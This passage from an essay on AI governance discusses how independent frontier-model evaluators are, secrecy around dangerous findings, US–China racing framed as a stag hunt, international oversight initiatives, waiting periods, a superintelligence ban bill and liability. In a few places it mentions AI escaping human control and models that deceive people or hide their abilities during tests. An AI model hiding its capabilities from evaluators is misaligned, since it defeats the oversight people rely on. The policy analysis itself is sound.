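Evaluators who take no money from companies can still be close to them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the established evaluators are too close to the top companies. The complaints centre on METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR also recently hired someone from Anthropic.

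METR answers that it takes no funding from frontier companies, and a spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. That timing addresses the charge that a board member's spouse was investigating the company, but it doesn't fully resolve the concern about close relationships, because people can know about a possible appointment in advance. Curi gives no evidence that such knowledge affected the investigation. Companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small and that former employees understand the models best.

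The planned standards authority could add to the overlap among overseers. According to 李, the companies have considered Christiano and METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, as scientific advisers, although they had not necessarily approached everyone on the list. Christiano also advises the federal testing centre. If one person advised both the government's tester and the industry's standards body while sitting on the board of a company's foundation, the three organisations would provide fewer than three independent checks.

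Critics also object to some evaluators' links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into preventing AI catastrophes. These links might make evaluators too quick to see danger, while friendships with company staff might make them too lenient. METR's reviews of Anthropic don't fit either accusation very well, because METR agreed that the risk was low but criticised the company's evidence. A shared outlook could still affect which questions evaluators ask, since people who worry mainly about AI escaping human control may spend less time on fraud or unsafe medical advice.

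Replacing these evaluators with ordinary contractors would not solve the problem. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients, so it has a reason to please them. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many evaluations measure performance but omit important safety questions. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models. They would be tough reviewers, but each would gain from delaying a rival and learning how the rival's models work.

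Bans on overseers going to work for a company they oversaw can help if they are narrow. Senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. A leak at the auditing regulator that Congress created in 2002 shows why such a rule is useful. Some of the regulator's employees gave KPMG, an accounting firm it inspected, secret lists of the audits it planned to examine. One employee had taken such information along when moving to KPMG. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

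Evidence is mixed on whether the prospect of an industry job makes regulators more lenient. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues found that SEC lawyers who later joined law firms that defend clients against the SEC had generally been tougher enforcers, perhaps because winning cases showed their skill. These findings suggest barring evaluators from joining a company they recently reviewed, but letting them work elsewhere in the industry. Because there are so few frontier companies, even this rule would exclude many good jobs, so the public body might have to pay evaluators during the waiting period.

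Experts should also publish their disagreements. In 2020, ten of eleven outside advisers to the Food and Drug Administration voted against treating one trial as primary evidence that an Alzheimer's drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. The agency approved the drug the next year anyway. Three advisers resigned in protest, Medicare sharply limited coverage, and the manufacturer later withdrew the drug. The published votes gave doctors and insurers a reason to doubt the approval. If two of six evaluators thought an AI model was unsafe, a Commerce Secretary who allowed its release would have to explain why they were wrong.

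### Findings that are too dangerous to publish

Most of these protections require public disclosure, which conflicts with the need to keep attack methods secret. Secrecy also makes capture easier because a company or an official can label an embarrassing finding as dangerous to keep it secret. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence in the November assessment that METR had found most informative, and readers could not judge whether the redactions were justified.

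The public can usually learn safely that a model has a dangerous ability, how severe it is and what the company has done about it. Only the method needs to stay secret, often just for a while. Google's security researchers, for example, normally give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing its details. Instructions for making a biological weapon would have to stay secret much longer.

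Someone other than the company or the president has to decide which parts of the report the public sees. A representative body with security clearances could read the full report and publish its own judgement. Britain has a parliamentary committee that does this for the intelligence agencies, but the prime minister must clear its reports. The committee sent its report on Russian interference to Boris Johnson in October 2019, and it came out nine months later, after a general election.

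The American Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose five members could read classified files, had more success. It examined the government's bulk collection of phone records and reported in January 2014 that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation into a threat to the United States. Two members published partial dissents. Congress ended the bulk collection the next year, without the public having to see the secret files. But in January 2025 Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members, which left it with one member and unable to function normally. A similar board for AI would be safer from such dismissals inside Congress.

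The House already has a suitable procedure. Its intelligence committee can vote to release secret information, and if the president objects within five days, the full House decides. In January 2018 the committee's Republican majority used this procedure to release a memo criticising the FBI's surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser. The committee held back the Democrats' reply, which came out about three weeks later with redactions.

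A congressional committee on AI could copy the five-day limit and apply it to company objections too. The rules could require the minority's reply to appear alongside any release, to prevent one party from releasing only what suits it. They could also let members who thought the committee was hiding a danger publish a short warning that left out the method. Senator Rockefeller had no such option in 2003 and could only seal a copy of his letter of objection.

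## Oversight when rival countries are racing

Even if Congress adopted every protection described so far, from embedded evaluators to a citizens' panel, it would have no power over a company in Beijing. Opponents of regulation therefore argue that oversight in one country only helps another take the lead. According to Landemore and Tang, "If we slow down, China wins" is the main argument that American companies and officials use against binding rules.

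The objection is weak against some forms of oversight. Evaluators who read incident reports in a company's offices hardly slow it down, and strict security rules may protect its lead by making its models harder to steal. Orders to stop work cause more delay. Suppose, for illustration, that American companies are 180 days ahead of Chinese ones. A 45-day hold on all work at the leading company would use up a quarter of its lead, and four such holds on every American company would eliminate the American lead. The objection therefore matters most for slowdowns that are long or apply to every company.

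### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma

Landemore and Tang published their reply on September 23, 2026, eleven days after Amodei's call to slow down. They describe a race between companies within each country and a race between the United States and China, whose governments each fear that holding back would give the other a strategic advantage. The race between countries is the companies' best excuse for racing each other, so ending it would make domestic rules harder for them to resist.

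Landemore and Tang think such a race is closer to a stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma it is often compared to, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The stag hunt comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag, enough food for days, only if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. All the hunters prefer the stag, so one leaves only after losing faith in the others. For AI, the stag is a pace slow enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is the temporary lead that one company or country gains by racing on.

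Invented payoffs show how much depends on the choice of game. Here "pacing" means limiting how fast one's AI advances.

| One side's choice | Payoff if the other side paces | Payoff if the other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 in the stag hunt, 5 in the prisoner's dilemma | 2 |

Let p be the chance that the other side paces. In the stag hunt, pacing is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth

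3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p.

Pacing is better when 4p > 2 + p, or when p, the chance that the other country also paces, is above two thirds. A government that puts this chance at 60% will race, although both countries would be better off if both paced.

If racing while the rival paces is worth 5 instead of 3, the expected value of racing is 2 + 3p, where p is the probability that the rival paces. That is more than the expected value of pacing, 4p, whatever p is. More trust doesn't help, because a government that is certain its rival will pace still gets 5 by racing and only 4 by pacing. Reassurance can be enough to stop a race in a stag hunt, but these payoffs make the game a prisoner's dilemma, which also requires penalties.

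Repeated play can provide the penalty. Suppose each side notices a breach after one round and then races in every later round. With these payoffs, both can keep pacing as long as the chance of another round is at least one third. Recursive self-improvement could undermine this, since a country that gained a decisive lead might not have to face another round.

A stag hunt is also harder with more players. With six companies, if one racer is enough to ruin the slowdown, each company needs a two-thirds chance that all five others will pace. If they decide independently, each of the five has to be about 92% likely to pace.

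### Which payoffs fit

The value a government places on racing alone depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is. Suppose a safe lead is worth 5, a catastrophe is worth 0, and pacing together is worth 4 because it avoids the danger. Racing alone is then worth less than joint pacing if the chance of catastrophe is above 20%. If a catastrophe is worth −15, because it would kill the racer's own citizens, a chance above 5% is enough. Two governments that want the same things can therefore rank racing alone and joint pacing differently because they disagree about the risk.

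Company leaders are divided over whether to slow down. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) lists executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX among those who want a slowdown, and the heads of Nvidia and Meta among those who want to press ahead. Nvidia sells chips to many of the racers, so it can profit whoever wins. Anthropic seems to see some value in slowing down even if rivals don't, since it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for them, though such a short delay is a weak test of this.

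In the United States, Trump played down the risks of AI in September, according to CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026). A president who sees little danger will value a lead highly, which points to a prisoner's dilemma. But his stated reason for rejecting a slowdown, that China would gain from it, fits either game, because a hunter in a stag hunt who expected the others to run off would say much the same. To tell the two apart, we would need to know what the US would do if it were certain that China was pacing. The unnamed Federal Trade Commission official who wanted to win the race "absolutely" gave one answer, but may not have spoken for the president.

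It is harder to judge whether China would benefit from a joint slowdown. Its best models are some months behind, so a slowdown might help it by stopping the leader from pulling further ahead. But it might also keep China in second place, which would give Beijing reason to ask for something in return, perhaps advanced chips, which some American politicians want to stop selling to China.

Landemore and Tang argue persuasively that an AI race need not be a prisoner's dilemma. However, they have not shown that both governments currently prefer joint restraint to being ahead, and their remedy depends on this preference.

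### Verification and a credible witness

Landemore and Tang want an "assurance mechanism" that lets each side see that the others are still cooperating. It consists of verification and a witness everyone believes. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit could provide some verification, but a rival company has little reason to trust evaluators who work on its competitor's terms, and a rival government has even less. As the witness, Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of frontier companies and national governments.

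Verification would make each side more confident that the other was pacing. It would also limit the damage from a breach, because a country that discovered one within weeks could start racing again. If early discovery raised the payoff for pacing alone from 0 to 1.5, each side would need only a one-third chance that the other would pace, down from two thirds, to justify pacing itself.

Countries have made arms control agreements both with and without inspections. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a class of nuclear missiles. American inspectors then spent 13 years at the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. Both teams checked what left the factories but generally stayed out of the production areas, which protected military secrets. The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspections, and the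 Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after signing it.

AI hardware would be easier to verify than training methods. The largest data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide, and inspectors could count the chips going in. But a better training method may be only a few pages of code, which inspectors at the site would not notice.

The members of a global assembly could not do this technical work. They could decide beforehand what counts as breaking the agreed pace, hear from verifiers in several countries and publish a verdict. The verdict would put public pressure on a government that cheated but might not reassure its rival. The Soviet and American governments sent their own inspectors instead of relying on a neutral public, and Washington and Beijing would probably want to do the same.

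Progress on the idea has also been slow. Landemore, Sorota and Tang proposed sortition for AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), well before the present race. In 2024, Landemore described plans to launch a permanent global assembly at a United Nations summit that September. In March 2025, Patel and Wilson wrote in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that organisers were still setting one up, and that it would start with climate. In September 2026, Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to bring citizens' deliberation into the UN's work on AI, was still holding workshops on how to run local assemblies.

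In Landemore's August plan, the UN would convene a global assembly, which would give the assembly official standing but make it less independent, because governments run the UN. Landemore also suggests that countries that refuse to take part could lose access to joint safety research and to favourable deals on chips and computing. Such penalties could work even in a prisoner's dilemma, because a loss of more than 1 would bring the lone racer's payoff of 5 below the 4 from joint pacing. But American companies design most of the advanced chips, so the threat would be much weaker against the US than against almost any other country.

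### What governments have agreed to so far

On September 21, 2026, Norway's prime minister and Finland's president launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), an appeal for mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. It also calls on UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes a capability threshold.

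Twenty-two leaders signed at first, including the president of the European Commission and leaders from Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, but none from the US or China. The internet policy specialist Konstantinos Komaitis writes in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (2026) that more than 30 countries had joined by mid-October. The proposed institution comes closest to what a stag hunt needs, but so far the signatories have only agreed that UN members should explore it.

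The UN has two new bodies for AI, but neither can order a company or a government to do anything. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives every country the same evidence. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss what to do, first met in Geneva in July. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI.

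The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wants to go further and set up a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year. He called for it at a summit in Barbados on November 23, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency and help for countries that cannot afford to do this alone. The next day he told the Security Council that countries also needed common ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to bring the governments together.

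In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, called for international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*. That deadline is weeks away, and governments have signed no treaty that sets them, which is not encouraging for Guterres's later deadline. Even if governments meet his deadline, AI time horizons will be about seven times longer by then at METR's 131-day doubling time.

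Nuclear history suggests that a narrow agreement could come sooner. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, which took more than three and a half years to set up. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments negotiated a convention on early notice of nuclear accidents and brought it into force in six months, and both superpowers signed it. But they were agreeing only to warn each other, which is much easier than agreeing to stop, and they did so after an accident had already happened.

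France's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security includes promises of this kind. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, were the first to sign it, on November 9. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The US, China, Google and Meta had not signed. Two weeks later, President Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. He wants to make acceptance of the call's principles a condition for access to markets, allAfrica reports. If the EU adopted that condition, a company that kept racing would risk losing hundreds of millions of potential customers, so it would gain less from racing alone.

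The US and China have mostly dealt with each other one-on-one. Axios reported that after a summit in September, the US announced an AI dialogue between the two countries and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements. In 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed a narrower principle than Bessent's, that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons.

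| Initiative | Who takes part | What binds them | How soon it could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway and Finland's call | More than 30 countries | Nothing | Only after states create the institution |
| UN panel and dialogue | UN member states | Nothing | The panel can publish briefs between its main reports, but cannot act on them |
| UN risk framework | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | Late 2027, if governments meet the deadline |
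| Paris Call | 18 leaders and 11 AI leaders by late November | Their public promise | An alert could go out the same day |
| US–China dialogue | The two leading AI powers | No published limits on AI development | Within hours, if both sides use the incident channel |

An AI incident channel is the fastest of these measures and also the easiest to ignore. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing refused. Officials on both sides will need to use an AI channel routinely before a crisis, so that they know who is calling and have some reason to answer.

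These arrangements could shorten the observing and judging stages for countries that would otherwise learn of a danger late, but none of them can stop a model. National governments would still have to decide and act under their own laws, so a warning from Beijing would be of little use to an American official who had no power to order a hold.

### Komaitis's network of national bodies

Komaitis supports the testing and incident reports in the September call but has doubts about a new global institution. He would build expertise in many countries first and then connect it, as the internet's founders did. No single organisation runs the whole internet. One develops the technical standards that let networks communicate, regional registries hand out numerical addresses, and another body coordinates domain names.

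His best example is internet security. In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disrupted much of the early internet, and the response was confused. The US set up a coordination centre, but it did not become a world authority. Other countries, companies and universities formed their own response teams, and in 1990 some of these teams created FIRST, a forum for sharing information and helping each other across borders, without a treaty.

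For AI, national institutes would test models, investigate incidents and share their methods so that test results from London and Nairobi could be compared. A researcher in Nairobi might notice dangers in a local language that evaluators in California would miss. The institutes would need accreditation, secure ways to exchange secrets and controlled access to models.

Some international cooperation on AI oversight already exists. Ten governments and regional bodies, including the US but not China, launched a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. In November 2026, Britain and Norway agreed to work together on AI security and international governance, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Agreements between pairs of countries are quicker to reach than a treaty among nearly 200.

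The comparison with the internet fails because access to AI is more restricted, and Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated. A response team in 1990 could study a worm on its own computers, but an institute in Nairobi cannot study an unreleased American model unless the company or the US government allows it. A network also cannot stop a country from racing, because its members can only report what they find.

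Institutes in other countries could provide the verification needed in a stag hunt, where each side gains from cooperating only if the other cooperates too. If institutes in Singapore, Kenya and Switzerland repeated the same test on an American and a Chinese model and got matching results, neither government would have to rely on its rival's word. The institutes would need access to both models, but granting it is a smaller concession than accepting a global regulator.

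### Whom a global overseer would represent

Within a country, representation usually means that each adult counts about equally. The UN General Assembly gives each country one vote, so Barbados, with about 280,000 people, has the same vote as India, which has roughly 5,000 times as many. A global assembly drawn by lot would instead represent countries roughly in proportion to their populations. Out of 1,000 members, about 180 would be Indian, 170 Chinese and 40 American, and the chance of including even one Barbadian would be about 3%.

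A body could combine the two principles. Most EU laws need the support of 55% of member countries, which must together contain at least 65% of the EU's population. A similar rule for AI would stop a few very large countries from outvoting everyone else, and many small ones from imposing rules on most of humanity. It would also slow decisions, so it suits setting limits in advance better than responding to an emergency.

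Small countries may care more about having some power of their own. allAfrica reports that Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and said this had to be a condition of sale. She also thought a frontier company should pay if its AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank. Her government could use such a switch without waiting for the US government to act, but the switch would not stop an attack by a model running elsewhere.

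In *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, Görgen (2026) objects to how companies and governments in rich countries plan for everyone else. He warns that the Global South could provide data, energy and minerals and lose jobs to AI while a few companies in two countries take the profits. Altman has proposed an international forum under American leadership that would make access to the technology depend on following its standards. In July, China and 28 other countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which promises to take the Global South's view into account. Neither gives ordinary people a direct vote, and splitting the world into two blocs would make it harder to coordinate the pace of AI development.

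Many people cannot choose the government that speaks for them. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, estimated that 72% of the world's population lived in autocracies in 2024. The foreign ministers of Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, both hereditary monarchies, were among the first signatories of the September call. Their signatures may help control AI, but they are weak evidence of what people in those countries want.

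Sortition could give such people a voice their governments deny them. It has worked on a small scale. In 2021 the organisers of a global climate assembly used population data to pick about 100 places around the world, and local groups recruited members nearby. The members met online and presented a non-binding declaration at that year's UN climate conference.

AI would be a harder subject, because governments treat it as a matter of national security. A member from an authoritarian country might fear punishment for criticising its AI programme, or officials there might coach members beforehand. Secret ballots and anonymity would offer some protection, but a state that monitors the internet could still find out who took part. Organisers could recruit emigrants instead, but emigrants often differ from the people who stayed. If Beijing refused to let anyone recruit in China, the assembly would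 exclude about a sixth of humanity, and the Chinese government would be unlikely to believe what it reported.

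## Slowing development, building state capacity, or relying on markets

A global assembly is years away at best, and many people who agree that governments are too slow for AI would deal with the problem differently. Some want to slow the technology down, others want government to prepare now and regulate later, and libertarians would mostly leave AI companies to their customers, insurers and the courts. Slowing AI gives governments more time to act, preparation helps them respond faster, and markets give companies a reason to avoid harm before any official gets involved.

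### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists Amodei and several of his Anthropic co-founders among the signatories, and the company itself also endorsed the letter.

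A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The employees turned to government because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, a situation that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls a prisoner's dilemma.

The employees wanted the ability to slow AI development, which is a smaller request than an actual slowdown. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a certain capability level arrives in a country or in the world. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, wants to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the nonprofit's plan would slow research, force companies to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues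 propose an international agreement, led by the US and China, to halt dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications available.

### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei considers a general pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. The law he outlined in November would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

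It would also bar a company that trains a much more capable model from using that model to improve later ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei intends this to limit recursive self-improvement.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It has also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay was mainly to protect the model's files better and improve its alignment (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic would extend it if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

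### How six weeks can shrink to three days

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The delay gains so little because Anthropic's researchers keep working with their existing models and lose only the extra help the new model would have given them.

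A simplified calculation shows the effect. If a new model makes research s times as fast, then getting it D days late postpones later results by

D × (1 − 1/s).

If the next model made research 7% faster (an invented figure), a 42-day delay would set research back by 42 × (1 − 1/1.07), or about 2.7 days. If the model doubled the speed of research, the same delay would set it back by 21 days.

A waiting period slows development more because it applies to every new model. Lifland estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. This assumes, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Fourteen-day waits throughout the same period would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four.

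Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that 14-day waits would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their results do not independently confirm Lifland's. They also point out that Amodei had hoped in September for "an extra year or two", which neither the 14-day nor the 60-day wait comes close to providing. The mathematician Olle Häggström is much angrier, and in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) he compares the 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

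If only one company waits, the gain may be even smaller, because a rival could reach the same capability first. Lifland would rather the government cap the computing power companies use for AI research, which would also limit what they can do with older models. His preferred course is to pause that research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China.

But the number of days gained doesn't capture all the benefits of a delay. If Anthropic's engineers use the six weeks to make the model's files harder to steal, the delay reduces the risk of theft even if the next dangerous capability arrives on almost the same date. A waiting period also gives overseers time to examine each model, which is far more useful to a government that has prepared for it. In the earlier invented example, the country with evaluators inside the company and a trigger needed 16 days to respond. A 14-day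 wait would end two days too soon for it, but a 60-day wait would leave 44 days to spare. The country that needed 120 days would still be unable to respond in time with a 90-day wait.

### Who gains from a slowdown

When Amodei writes about the dangers of AI, some critics say he is protecting his market position or using fear to slow competitors. *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* rejects this charge, citing his willingness to take opposing arguments seriously. However, even a sincere proposal can help the company that makes it.

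Whether a rule favours the leading AI companies depends on what it requires and whom it covers. A waiting period that covers only the most capable models slows the leaders most and gives everyone else time to catch up. Audits and licences can favour the leaders if they also cover startups. Amodei also wants the US to keep its export controls on chips, which hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals, although he has security reasons for that too. Legislators can deal with much of this by looking at whom each rule would burden.

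### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to outlaw superintelligence permanently. Their *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines it as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or AI capable of disempowering humanity. The definition also covers systems that someone could easily modify to match or exceed those abilities. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

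The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then submit their plans before development and get approval before public deployment. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the bill would ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Some employees of AI companies support the bill, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass Congress.

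The definitions are the bill's weakest part. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the prohibited traits. Someone would still have to judge which systems the ban covers, so it might not avoid slow decisions even though Congress makes the choice only once. Officials could ban an ordinary chatbot if they read "deceive" broadly, or might miss a model that hides its abilities during tests if they read it narrowly.

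Support for regulation doesn't always extend to a ban. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the Senate in 2023 that the US needed an AI agency, and he thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he opposes a permanent ban by one country. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the act's sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted a more measured approach.

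### Radical optionality

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock would avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare the government to regulate quickly and well. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, rest their case on four assumptions:

1. Within ten years, AI may change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such AI could do, what risks and benefits it would bring or how best to manage them.
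3. A technology with such important military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Competent institutions take years to build.

If all four are true, a government that waits for clear danger will start too late, and one that writes detailed rules now will probably get them wrong. California's vetoed bill SB 1047, for example, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months after the legislature passed it, the Chinese startup DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. An agency could have updated the threshold without waiting for the legislature to pass another bill.

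Winter and Bullock want companies to publish safety information and report more sensitive details confidentially to the federal government. They would protect employees who report a serious danger even when nobody has broken a law. They also support audits, better government testing and triggers. The burden on companies can be very small. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

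The "radical" part of Winter and Bullock's proposal is the budget. They would have governments spend almost without limit, because even a 5% chance of helping with such an important transition would justify the cost. For example, the Institute for Progress has proposed $84 million a year for the federal testing centre. With a 5% chance each year of preventing a disaster, the centre would pay for itself if the disaster would have cost at least $84 million / 0.05, or about $1.7 billion. This calculation leaves out the harm officials could do by misusing new powers. Because of that danger, Winter and Bullock want limits on what Congress delegates, with continued oversight by Congress and the White House.

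Winter and Bullock also argue that their measures are more politically realistic than a ban. They are probably right, but modest measures can stall too, as the testing centre's budget shows. Officials also have to use their options in time, which Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors failed to do. Triggers would reduce this problem, so they may be the most important item on the list.

### If research becomes too dangerous, redirect it

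The Institute for Progress builds on the same idea but focuses on automated AI research. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested the claims behind the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which gave little specific evidence for them.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) found some support for employees' claim that companies are close to fully automating AI research. In one open-ended project on AI safety, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers given similar time. But in August, the research group Epoch AI's benchmarks still showed no recent acceleration. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the increase. METR's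 estimate strengthens the employees' claim, although it covers only one company.

Fist and colleagues think "pacing" is too vague to guide policy, so they propose a conditional version. Experts would identify the riskiest kinds of automated research and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to shift staff and computing power towards spreading existing AI, making models safer or strengthening society's defences. Under this plan, AI might still improve much faster than it does today. Measuring when a company has crossed a threshold would be difficult, as it would be with the SAFE draft's limits on capability growth.

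Fist and colleagues make 23 recommendations, including a larger testing budget, better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and tighter controls on chip exports. They also want government and industry to build a data centre whose activities outsiders could fully verify, which might one day help the US and China check each other's promises. Most of these measures would be useful even if AI research were never fully automated. They also think that without preparation, a sudden AI-driven disruption might lead to panicked, poorly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres.

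### What markets and insurers can do

Winter and Bullock describe the libertarian writer Adam Thierer's version of the market approach, in which the government would enforce existing laws and help industry set voluntary standards. Its advantage is that nobody has to predict every danger, because a company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to look for problems that no regulator has listed. The threat of a lawsuit can also change the company's behaviour today, even if the trial would take years.

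Supporters can point to nuclear power as an example of the harm bad regulation can do. Winter and Bullock write that strict rules arguably made nuclear power too expensive, and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that cheaper plants would have prevented. A mistaken halt to AI might likewise delay cures.

Insurance can add private inspection. From 1866 the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company inspected the boilers it insured, because it would have to pay if they exploded. An AI insurer could charge less to companies with good security, or refuse to cover a model that failed a test. It could change its prices as soon as it learned of a new danger, without waiting for a legislature.

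Competition for staff might help too. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that some candidates may praise a practice to seem like a good fit for Anthropic, which would give rivals a false impression of what matters to applicants.

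Markets are weakest at preventing the largest harms. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the owners can lose at most the value of the company, so their expected loss is only $10 billion. A $30 billion safeguard that removed the danger would greatly benefit society but lose money for shareholders. Lawsuits might also be impossible after an accident that killed most people.

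Insurers would have similar trouble. They have few past accidents to base prices on, and one flaw in a widely used model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. In the 1950s, for example, private insurers would cover only about $60 million per nuclear plant. In 1957 Congress promised up to $500 million more and limited the owners' liability, which left the public with much of the risk from the largest accidents.

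Many AI harms also affect people who are not customers. They cannot switch to a safer supplier when a company uses a dangerous model internally, and they may never find out which model helped a criminal. Winter and Bullock add that people usually trust markets to manage AI only if they doubt it will become extremely powerful, since hardly anyone would leave the sale of nuclear weapons to the market. Amodei wants both safety regulation and liability and thinks neither is enough alone, and Mowshowitz agrees.

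### Comparing the approaches

| | Slowing AI | Building capacity | Markets and liability | Real-time representative oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
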